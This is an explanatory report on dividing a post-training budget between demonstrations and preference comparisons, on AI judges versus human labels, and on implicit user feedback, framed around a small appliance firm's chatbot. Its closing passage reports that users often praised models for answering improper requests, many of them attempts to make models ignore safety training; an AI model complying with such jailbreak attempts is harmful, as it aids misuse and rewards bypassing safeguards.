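At most of the ratios they tried, it was better to do some SFT and then spend most of the money on comparisons. Spending mainly on SFT made sense only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. Demonstrations are rarely that cheap for a firm that has to pay for them, but the appliance firm already has 300.

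### How exact the split has to be

Wang and colleagues looked for the range of splits that work nearly as well as the best one. They call this the near-optimal region:

R = {r between 0 and 1 : P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × P(best)}

Here *r* is the share of the budget that goes to SFT, P(r) is the trained model's score with that split, P(best) is the highest score at any split, and ε is the loss the team will tolerate. Suppose a model scores as follows:

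| Share for SFT | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 60 | 58 | 55 | 50 |

The best score is 60. With a tolerance of 10%, any split that scores at least 54 qualifies, so the region runs from 25% to 75% and covers half of the possible range. With a tolerance of 5%, the cut-off is 57 and the region runs only from 25% to 50%.

The study tested models from three families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the same four kinds of task. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the region at 10% tolerance covered 55 to 75% of possible splits on most tasks. The general pattern also held when GRPO replaced DPO.

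A 10% tolerance can hide a difference that matters to a business. If a chatbot resolves 60% of chats at the best split, a split that resolves 54% still counts as near-optimal. With 200 chats a day at $5 per failure, the lower rate would cost the appliance firm an extra $60 a day.

The region can also be wide because training of any kind makes little difference. On helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 2.0 before training and about 2.3 at the larger budget. The untrained model already had 87% of the trained model's score, so almost any split would score within 10% of the best.

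The region usually widened as models got larger, partly because the margin was 10% of the score and larger models scored higher. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed margin instead, the region for Llama on maths narrowed as the models got larger.

The region of near-optimal splits also widened as demonstrations became more expensive relative to comparisons, so a team with cheap demonstrations has less room for error. When a demonstration cost half as much as a comparison, only one split was near-optimal for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on maths, even at 10% tolerance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the region covered a quarter of the range.

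### Finding the split with a small model

Because the regions for small and large models mostly overlapped, Wang and colleagues propose a test on a small model, which they call a proxy:

1. Take the smallest model in the same family as the target and train it at the full data budget with SFT shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.
2. Choose a tolerance between 5% and 10%.
3. Find the splits within that tolerance of the best score, and use the midpoint of their range for the large model.

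In the example above, a 10% tolerance would give SFT a 50% share, and a 5% tolerance would give it 37.5%. Across their existing runs on models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, the test picked a split that was within tolerance for the large model 94.3% of the time with a 5% tolerance and 97.1% with a 10% tolerance.

Dividing the budget in half was much less reliable at the strict tolerance than using splits taken from the small model. On helpfulness with Llama models, the even split fell within 5% of the best 20% of the time, compared with 95% for the small model's splits. At 10% tolerance, the figures were 70% and 100%. Five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples cost about $2.10 in computing, the same as one run of an 8-billion-parameter model.

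The test saves computing but not annotation. To try both 0% and 100% SFT at a budget of 1,000 examples, a team needs 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 demonstrations, which is twice what it meant to buy. The test suits a team that already has plenty of data or can use cheap AI-written examples instead. A firm that is deciding which type of example to pay its staff to write cannot use it directly.

A team that does run the test should score the models after both stages. Kang et al. (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, report that training only on short examples can raise a model's score after SFT but often lowers it after reinforcement learning.

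Most importantly for a small organisation, the scaling analysis leaves out every budget under 5,000 examples. Results below that size were noisy, and the ranking of the splits changed from one budget to the next. When Wang and colleagues included budgets from 1,000 examples upwards, the same trends appeared but were weaker. For budgets around 1,000, they recommend trying the splits directly on the target model. They cite the earlier study for the view that SFT alone is best at that size, so their work doesn't independently confirm it.

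The noise may come partly from undertraining. The experiments applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which Thinking Machines Lab found clearly worse than applying it to every layer. On most tasks, training also ran at a low learning rate for one pass over the data, or about 62 updates for 1,000 demonstrations.

### What comparisons add to well-tuned SFT

Some teams have found that DPO often adds little when SFT has already gone well. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used GPT-2, a 2019 base model with 124 million parameters. One task, with 283,011 training examples, was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. Each figure comes from one run, so the ranking could be due to chance.

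DPO could add little here because each pair only contrasted the correct label with the incorrect one, so it contained no information that SFT lacked. There was no cold start, probably because the model only had to choose between two labels rather than learn a new way of writing.

Their other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with 131 poems for training. DPO raised a text-overlap score by 0.19 points with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65, but changing only the random seed moved the score by about as much. A set of 325 pairs gave no improvement. It covered only 65 poems, with up to five rejected versions of each, so a team buying comparisons should probably spread them over as many prompts as it can.

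If the chosen answers are good enough to imitate, SFT on those answers alone may provide most of the benefit of training on the full pairs. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports that, for filling gaps in code, SFT on the chosen answers tied with ORPO on the full pairs, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. One reason for the collapse may be that DPO can reward a model for continuing past the end of the gap.

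Comparisons seem more useful for making a model produce good solutions consistently than for teaching it new ones. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes models trained on logic problems whose solutions software can check. With 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version alone solved another 8. With 27 billion parameters, DPO raised the share of answers that passed verification by 4.6 percentage points.

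People's needs are harder to score, and the results on them are mixed. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), several teams built their own training data and compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. On 100 prompts from other teams, one team's DPO model won 9 comparisons against its SFT-only model and lost 11, while another team's won 40 and lost 22. The rest were ties or joint failures.

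One result, however, favours comparisons. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model with six methods on the same data in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. DPO, which learns from comparisons, scored 93.5% on school maths, while the other methods scored 87 to 88%. The benefit of comparisons depends on the model and the task, so a small team should try a small batch before paying for a large one.

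### Starting from an instruction-tuned model

Both budget studies began with base models, while the appliance firm would begin with a model that already answers customers. Li provides direct evidence about this starting point, because all of the runs used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. On school maths, the better method depended on the size of the model:

| Parameters | Before training | SFT | DPO |
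|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% |

(The 3-billion-parameter model scored so low because it ignored the required answer format. More lenient marking gave it 62.9% before training.)

At 7 billion parameters, SFT barely helped and DPO added 8 points. Li trained that model with LoRA and the smaller ones with full fine-tuning, but LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, so the switch to LoRA probably doesn't explain the reversal.

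The type of data may explain some of the gap. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, while DPO used pairs of the model's own answers. A model that already solves three-quarters of the problems may have little to learn from someone else's solutions, and copying them may disrupt its formatting. Lenient marking raised the SFT score at 7 billion parameters by 3.9 points, about half of the gap. The SFT and DPO scores at that size also each come from what is effectively a single run, because a software bug made runs with different random seeds identical, and Li reran only smaller models after fixing it.

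These results show that the small-model test can mislead. A firm that tried SFT and DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model would choose SFT, but DPO would be the better choice at 7 billion parameters. The two studies don't contradict each other, since Li tested each method alone and Wang and colleagues tested mixtures, but nobody has shown that the best mixture for one size of instruction-tuned model is also the best for another.

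*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) is more useful for choosing the order of training. It compares training methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, using five tests related to following the operator's standing instructions. DPO alone scored 13 to 54 percentage points higher than SFT alone on three tests, but 21 and 30 points lower on the other two. SFT followed by DPO beat SFT alone on all five.

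An instruction-tuned model can also have a cold start when the task needs a form of reply it doesn't yet use. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) describes chatbots that ask for missing details and then call software tools. Preference training without SFT made an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model worse on every measure except asking for details. After SFT, preference training improved that skill by 17% over SFT alone, but made the model 10% worse at recognising when no tool was suitable.

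*Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) found the opposite when the training answers were close to what the model already wrote. DPO on the model's own answers to factual questions beat SFT, and running SFT first did not improve on DPO alone. The need for SFT therefore seems to depend more on how far the desired answers are from the model's current ones than on whether the model is called "base" or "instruct".

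Some of the broader patterns seem to carry over. *Intern-S1* (2025) reports similar results from base and instruction-tuned starting points in one comparison, but better results from the instruction-tuned one in coding. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that performance in reinforcement learning on maths followed a power law from both starting points. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon et al., 2026) found that training an instruction-tuned model on small amounts of data caused little forgetting and little improvement in its earlier abilities.

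None of this work shows at what budget comparisons become worthwhile for an instruction-tuned model. The figure of 1,000 examples comes from experiments on base models that had to learn how to answer at all. The threshold could well be lower for a chatbot that only needs a new style, but that is a guess.

### A split for the appliance firm

If the firm sets aside $201 of its $1,000 for a test and about $9 for computing, it has about $790 left for new data. If a support agent can compare two drafts in a minute, each comparison costs $0.67, about a tenth of the $6.67 cost of a new reply.

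| How the firm spends $790 | New replies | New comparisons | Total examples, with the 300 it has | Share for SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on replies | 118 | 0 | 418 | 100% |
| Half on each | 59 | 589 | 948 | 38% |
| All on comparisons | 0 | 1,179 | 1,479 | 20% |

The rule that SFT does better below 1,000 examples assumes that both kinds of example cost the same. Here each new reply costs as much as ten comparisons, so the rule does not settle the choice. Going from 300 to 418 replies should also bring only a small improvement under the power law for SFT, because it is less than half a doubling. Once the firm has used its 300 replies, comparisons are probably the better purchase.

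It should still run SFT first. Otherwise, both drafts in a pair will sound like the old chatbot, and a support agent can only pick the less bad one. After SFT, some drafts should sound like the staff, and training on comparisons can make those drafts more common.

The firm can find out what data it needs by having the newly trained chatbot write four drafts for each of 20 customer questions. If the drafts are all good, it can stop and keep the remaining money. If some are good and some bad, comparisons should help. If every draft on a topic is bad, the chatbot needs demonstrations of how to handle that topic.

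Suppose the drafts on warranty claims are always poor and the rest are uneven. The firm could pay $133 for 20 new warranty replies and add them to the SFT data. It could then spend $201 on 300 comparisons of the retrained chatbot's own drafts. Each comparison should use a different question. None of the questions should come from the SFT set, because Raghavendra and colleagues got worse results in early experiments when they reused prompts across the two stages. These purchases would leave $456, enough for another $201 test and, if the first batch helped, about 380 more comparisons.

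## Preference labels from an AI judge, compared with human labels

It costs the appliance firm about $0.67 to have a support agent compare two drafts, and an AI judge can do it for about a cent. For the $201 that 300 staff comparisons cost, the firm could have a judge label nearly 20,000 pairs. But the judge will make mistakes that the staff would not, and some kinds of mistake do far more damage than others.

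### The labelling pipeline

The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. The firm collects prompts. Questions from its log will do, once it has removed personal details and set aside the questions it needs for SFT and testing.
2. The chatbot writes two answers to each question, with enough randomness in its output that they differ.
3. The judge reads the question, both answers and the firm's written criteria, then picks the better answer. It also needs the relevant facts, such as the returns policy.
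4. The judge compares the answers again in the opposite order, because judges tend to favour one position.
5. For a steadier label, the judge votes several times and the majority wins.
6. The firm drops the ties.
7. The firm trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested several of these choices on Google's PaLM 2 models. They asked the judge to output "1" or "2", recorded the probability it gave to each, and averaged the results over both orders of the drafts. If the judge gives draft A a probability of 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60%, so A becomes the chosen reply, but by a smaller margin than the first order alone would suggest. The largest judge picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

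Lee and colleagues got their best AI judge to agree with human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs by giving it a detailed definition of a good summary and asking it to explain its reasoning before choosing. That is about as high as could be expected, since people agreed with one another on 73 to 77% of such pairs. With a one-line instruction, agreement was 76.1%. Adding worked examples mostly did not help, and adding eight lowered agreement to 69.8%.

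Small gains in agreement with human labels can matter, though the evidence here is a single comparison. The team trained one model on labels with 76.1% agreement and another on labels with 78.0%, and people preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time.

Extra votes average out random variation in the judge's answers, but they can't correct an error that the judge repeats every time. In the same experiments, averaging over 16 explanations lowered agreement from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. Getting varied explanations required adding randomness to the judge's output, and agreement fell as randomness increased. Four explanations gave almost the same result as 16, so the drop probably came from worse explanations and not from the voting.

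### From Constitutional AI to RLAIF

AI labels were first used to train models to avoid harm. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an assistant trained with a short list of written principles and no human labels for harmfulness. One motive was to avoid collecting new human labels whenever the objective changed. The appliance firm would get the same benefit, because it could rerun the judge overnight after revising its style guide.

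That work did not compare AI labels directly with human ones. Lee and colleagues did, using the same pairs with either the original human labels or a judge's. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a small PaLM 2 model. People judged the results:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
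| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and correcting for length lowered their win rates to 59% and 61%. On a third task, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training on either.

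Even a poor judge's labels improved the model. The smallest PaLM 2 model, used as the judge, agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet people preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time.

Lee and colleagues put the cost of a GPT-4 label at $0.06, including a second comparison with the responses in reverse order, and the cost of a human label at $0.67. They estimated the human figure from Google's price list for a 304-word text. AI labels have since become much cheaper. At July 2026 rates for Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight model, the same number of tokens would cost about $0.0006.

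*UltraFeedback* (2023) showed that AI labels could also support a general-purpose dataset. A reward model trained only on its AI feedback was, on average, over 6 percentage points more accurate than other open reward models at predicting human preferences. Lambert describes how AI feedback then spread from labelling pairs to testing models and to scoring answers against written rubrics during reinforcement learning.

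### Picking the best of several answers

A judge can also select demonstrations for SFT. The chatbot writes several answers to a question, the judge picks the best, and the firm trains on that answer alone.

The gain from each extra draft shrinks quickly. If draft quality follows a bell curve, the best of four drafts is on average 1.03 standard deviations better than a typical draft. The best of eight is 1.42 better, and the best of 16 is 1.77 better. These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the gain is half as large, so picking from 16 drafts with that judge achieves less than picking from four with a perfect one.

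This method can only select from what the chatbot already writes, so it doesn't help when every draft is wrong. It also discards the losing drafts, which DPO could use as rejected answers.

### Human and synthetic pairs for the same money

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of labels, which leaves out the main attraction of AI labels, their low price. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, instead spent the same amount of money on each kind of label. They trained the base models Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on two tasks, answering helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. Each run used LoRA, with SFT on the chosen answers followed by DPO on the same pairs. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers.

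The human-labelled pairs came from public datasets, at an estimated $1.30 each. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated conversations or posts using random descriptions of people, then wrote two candidate answers for each. Qwen-3-32B voted 32 times on which answer was better. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
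|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent on helpfulness and the first $100 spent on summarisation. The win rate then levelled off or fell. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data.

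Human data for helpfulness had little effect until the budget reached $13,000. At that budget, Llama and Qwen did better with HelpSteer3, the best human source, than with the best synthetic data, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama won 59% of comparisons after training on $13,000 of human pairs, and 72% after training on synthetic data that cost at most $1,000.

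The results at low budgets are weak partly because the small amount of human data allowed little training. With 76 pairs, batches of 16 and two passes over the data, each stage makes only ten updates.

The human and synthetic datasets differed in their answers as well as their labels. The human summarisation labels date from 2020 and mostly compare summaries by the language models of that time. A newer model wrote the synthetic answers, and SFT copied whichever answers it was given. The results therefore favour a modern synthetic dataset over an old human one, but they don't show that an AI judge chooses better than a person. Lee and colleagues tested this more cleanly by changing only the labels, and they found a tie.

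The appliance firm would use its own chatbot's drafts either way, so it only has to choose who labels them.

### When human data made the model worse

Qwen-2.5-7B could already summarise before training, and a small amount of human data made it worse:

| Human pairs | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
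| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset damages an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. The other two models had almost none of that skill to lose. DPO ran at a tenth of SFT's learning rate for the same few updates, so most of the early damage probably came from SFT on mediocre summaries.

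This is a warning for the appliance firm, which has 300 replies and a chatbot that already works. The firm's replies are better than summaries by 2020 models, but it should still check whether SFT improves the chatbot before paying for any preference comparisons.

Training on another source of human labels, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, made all three models worse. In this dataset, the chosen answer is a Reddit comment that outscored an earlier comment on the same post. Banerjee and colleagues kept only four question-and-answer forums, took one pair per post, and required the winner to have more than twice the loser's score, but these filters did not close the gap with HelpSteer3.

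They mainly blame the votes, because people also upvote comments for being funny or visible. But Lee and colleagues had tried AI labels on the same dataset and also found no meaningful improvement after correcting for length. The comments themselves are probably part of the problem too, since forum comments are poor examples of how an assistant should reply.

### Mixing the two sources

Banerjee and colleagues found that splitting one budget between human and synthetic pairs worked worse than spending it all on the better source in nearly every case they tested. For helpfulness, a human pair cost about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so spending 90% of the money on human data would still buy 14 synthetic pairs for every human pair. They therefore tested splits of $13,000 that gave 95 to 99% to human data. On summarisation, Llama trained on the mixtures won 52 to 56% of comparisons,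 compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

Lee and colleagues had found much the same with a reward model trained on both kinds of label. It gave a win rate of 71% over the starting model, not significantly different from the 74% for human labels alone. Both teams only pooled the data. Using the human labels to find or correct the judge's mistakes has worked better in other experiments.

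### Answers that stop too early

More synthetic data sometimes made a model worse, and an increase in answers that stopped mid-sentence was an early sign. When the budget for Olmo's helpfulness data rose to $1,000, its win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. On summarisation, Llama's win rate fell as its share of unfinished answers rose from 1.6% to 8.1%.

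The firm can count such answers with a short script, using the same questions after every training run. A sharp rise is a reason to run a full test, but the model may have problems even if the rate is steady. The check also fails if the training answers omit the final full stop, as many Reddit summaries do. The firm would have to allow for replies that end with an agent's name.

### Why the judging cost so much

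Nearly all the money for synthetic data went on judging:

| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the conversations and answers | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging, at 32 votes a pair | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Pairs left after dropping ties | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Cost per pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |

Judging made up 98.5% of the cost for helpfulness and 99.4% for summarisation. A single vote matched the final majority 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summarisation, so the extra votes usually didn't change the result. Using two votes, one for each order of the responses, would have reduced the cost for helpfulness to about $0.0008 per pair, but more pairs would have ended in ties.

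Banerjee and colleagues could generate as many prompts as they liked, so fewer votes on more pairs would probably have been better value. A firm with only 300 suitable questions has no reason to economise on votes, because 32 votes on each would cost it about $3.

### How far the result reaches

An AI judge scored all of these models, and its preferences may overlap with those of the AI judge that labelled the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues checked the scoring judge against two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with one author 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. With only 50 comparisons per task, each figure has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.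 The team did not check Qwen-3-32B, which labelled the training data, against people.

The price of human labels is also an estimate, based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. The conclusions held at any price from $1.00 to $1.60. Careful labels may cost more, because *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports using three to five annotators for each pair. At $0.67 per label, each pair would cost $2.01 to $3.35.

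The 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the synthetic data probably limited how good the trained models could become. A stronger one might allow better results but would cost more. All three trained models were base models before this training, and a chatbot that already answers customers might stop improving sooner.

### Random mistakes and repeated ones

If an AI judge's mistakes are random, the firm can make up for them with more labels. Suppose support staff prefer replies with a greeting in 55% of pairs, and the firm wants to detect this slight preference. If a judge flips a quarter of the labels at random, the share becomes

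0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5%

The preference has fallen from 5 points above an even split to 2.5. The random error in a share measured from *n* labels is about 50 ÷ √n points. With 400 clean labels, the error is 2.5 points, half the size of the original preference. For the error to be half the size of the smaller preference, it must fall to 1.25 points, which takes 1,600 noisy labels, or about four for each clean one.

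In general, if a share ε of labels is flipped, the number needed to replace one clean label is about 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)²:

| Labels flipped at random | Labels needed to replace one clean label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that, in training experiments with fewer than 30% of labels wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong but did harm at 50%.

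At a cent per AI label and $0.67 per staff label, AI labels are the better buy until about 44% of them are wrong. This assumes the staff make no mistakes, so the real threshold is higher. It also assumes that the firm has enough different questions and that the judge's mistakes are random.

The last assumption is the weak one. Suppose that, when two replies differ mainly in length, staff prefer the shorter one 60% of the time and the judge prefers it 45% of the time. The firm could measure its staff's preference to within about 5 points with 100 staff comparisons, while 10,000 AI labels would give it a very precise estimate of the judge's preference, which is 15 points below the staff's. DPO on the AI labels would then train the chatbot to write longer replies than the staff want, and more AI labels would only make this more certain.

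An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated in certain kinds of pairs. A judge that agrees with staff on 75% of pairs may be slightly unreliable everywhere, or nearly perfect on deliveries and very unreliable on warranties. The firm has to sort the disagreements by topic and length to find out.

### Giving confident labels more weight

A judge is usually less accurate on close pairs, so it makes sense to rely on those labels less. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight

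C = 2 × [σ(s₁ − s₂) − 0.5]

The judge's scores for the chosen and rejected answers are s₁ and s₂. If the scores differ by 0.2, the weight is 0.10, and if they differ by 2, it is 0.76. When the judge's confidence is accurate, σ(s₁ − s₂) is the chance that the label is right, which is 1 − ε. The weight is then 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which random flips shrink a preference in the calculation above.

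Afzali and colleagues trained tiny judges, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, on human labels for 30% of a dataset and had them label the rest. The judges matched the human labels on only 63 to 69% of pairs. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on helpful and harmless dialogue and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of an SFT model. The win rate was 71.1% with human labels, 72.0% with the judge's unweighted labels and 75.2% with weighted ones. Weighting also did better than keeping only the most confident 30 or 40% of pairs.

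These figures come from single runs. The team also trained the SFT models on different chosen answers, depending on who labelled them. If the team compared each DPO model with its own starting point, a worse starting point could make the improvement look larger. The method also needs many human labels, since even 20% of the dialogue dataset is 34,000 labels.

The appliance firm can use the same weighting without training a judge, by calculating the weights from an off-the-shelf judge's votes. If the judge splits its 32 votes on a pair 24 to 8, the winner's share is 0.75 and the pair gets a weight of 0.5. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 1. The weighting doesn't help with repeated mistakes, because a judge that is wrong about the warranty every time will also be unanimous.

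### Correcting the judge with a few trusted labels

Repeated mistakes can be measured by having the judge and a person label the same pairs. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this into the DPO loss:

corrected loss = A − (B − H)

*A* is the average loss on the pairs that only the judge labelled. *B* is the average loss on the trusted pairs with the judge's labels, and *H* is the same average with the trusted labels. A trusted pair's contributions to *B* and *H* cancel when its two labels agree; otherwise, the correction pushes the model towards the trusted label.

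The researchers tested the method with judges they had deliberately biased. For summaries, the judge favoured longer ones and agreed with the trusted labels on 63.1% of pairs. The comparison was with ordinary DPO on the pooled labels, and the win rates are against reference summaries:

| Trusted share of labels | Pooled labels | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
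| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

Training only on trusted labels reached 81.6%, so the correction recovered part of the loss, but far from all of it.

Another AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, produced the trusted labels for summaries and also scored these results. When GPT-6 Luna scored them instead, the correction made almost no difference at 5% (69.9% against 69.5%). The gain at 20% was about 2 points. Each figure comes from one trained model.

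The method also puts a lot of weight on a few human labels. If the firm had 2,000 AI-labelled pairs and 100 staff-labelled ones, each disagreement would count as much as 20 ordinary pairs. For a pair where the labels disagree, H − B simplifies to −m, where *m* is β times the difference in log-probability changes that DPO normally uses. This falls linearly without limit, whereas the ordinary DPO loss flattens out, so the push from a disagreement doesn't fade as training goes on. One careless label from a support agent could therefore seriously harm the model, and a small firm would do better to fix the judge's instructions.

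### Sending the hard cases to people

If people can check only a few labels, they should mostly check those the judge probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find them:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels.
3. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. If it gives the rejected answer a similar or higher score, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data and is suspect.
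4. People relabel a batch of suspect pairs. Software simply flips the labels with the strongest conflict.
5. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels, repeated several times for emphasis, together with the AI labels that look safest. It then returns to step 3.

In tests, the labels in existing human datasets stood in for the people. With human labels for 6% of the dialogue data, the reward model's agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of the summary data, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team then used the reward models to relabel all the pairs and trained on them with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the results with an SFT model:

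| Source of labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with a random 6–7% from people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with a targeted 6–7% from people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On dialogue, targeted human labels raised agreement by 8.9 points over AI labels alone, while the same number of random ones raised it by 3.3. This may explain why simply mixing human and AI labels failed elsewhere. But when Xu and colleagues did not repeat the human labels or filter out doubtful AI ones, five rounds of targeted labelling raised agreement by less than a point.

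Even these small percentages amount to many human labels because the datasets are large. Afzali and colleagues' figures imply a dataset of 170,000 dialogue pairs, and six per cent of that would be about 10,000 human labels. A firm with 2,000 pairs probably has too few to train a useful reward model and can look at split votes instead.

People can also use the hard cases to improve the judge's instructions, which affects every label. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a process in which several language models label the same material and experts review only the cases where the models disagree. The experts' input is then used to revise the codebook, the written rules for labelling. A few hours of expert work produced a codebook that outperformed one developed through months of expert annotation and revision. That project labelled single items, not preference pairs, but the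 same approach should work for a firm's criteria for good replies.

For the $201 that 300 staff comparisons would cost, the appliance firm could combine these ideas:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| A support agent and the judge label the same 100 pairs, and the firm rewrites the criteria where they disagree | $67 |
| The judge labels 2,000 new pairs with the revised criteria | $20 |
| The agent relabels the 130 pairs with the closest votes and 40 random unanimous ones | $114 |

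The agent checks the 40 unanimous pairs to catch the judge's confident mistakes, which split votes can't reveal. If the agent overrules the judge on only two or three, the firm can reasonably train on the rest. If the agent overrules it on ten, the firm should find out what those pairs have in common before training on anything.

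## Implicit feedback from users

The appliance firm's customers already comment on its chatbot's replies without being asked or paid. A message such as "no, I asked about the toaster" points to a bad reply. Turning these messages into training data is much harder than collecting them, because the same customer behaviour can have several causes and customers are sometimes wrong.

### What each signal can show

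| What the customer does | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the question | The reply missed the point | The first question may have been unclear |
| Corrects the reply | Which part is wrong, and perhaps the right answer | The customer may be mistaken about the policy |
| Complains without a correction | Something is wrong | The customer may dislike the policy, not the reply |
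| Edits the text | Which words to change | The edit may add facts the chatbot never had |
| Asks for another version | The first one wasn't good enough | The customer may just want a choice |
| Accepts the reply or says thanks | It seemed useful at the time | The customer may not have noticed an error |
| Leaves | The problem is solved, or the customer has given up | The log looks the same either way |

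Edits are probably the most useful signal for a small firm, but they exist only where someone uses the chatbot's text as a draft. If support agents correct drafts before sending them, the firm has two answers to the same question, the draft and the edited version. It can use both as a preference pair, or use the edited version alone as a demonstration.

Corrections and complaints are common in long conversations. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 public chats, and found that more than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which messages counted as feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would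 probably do better, but the firm should check it against about 100 messages that a support agent has labelled.

The mouse and gaze data that Chang and colleagues recorded also carry some information. The data came from 59 paid workers who asked 1,336 questions over several turns. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64% and nearly tripled the relative improvement from DPO across eight models. But 36% of the reward model's labels are still wrong, and even if the errors are random, it takes about 13 such labels to replace one clean one. A kettle shop also has no good reason to record its customers' gaze with a webcam.

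### Marking replies good or bad

The simplest way to train on a log is to have a classifier label each reply as good or bad based on the customer's next message. KTO can then use these labels for training.

Liu and colleagues tried this on two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, with mixed results. Training Vicuna with KTO on chats from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, left its score on short questions unchanged at 6.09 out of 10 and lowered its score on harder ones from 26.0 to 21.3. Training Mistral with KTO on WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations, raised its score on short questions from 3.09 to 5.08.

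Praise was a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Reading them showed that users often praised a model for answering an improper request instead of refusing. In LMSYS, many of these requests were attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safety training.

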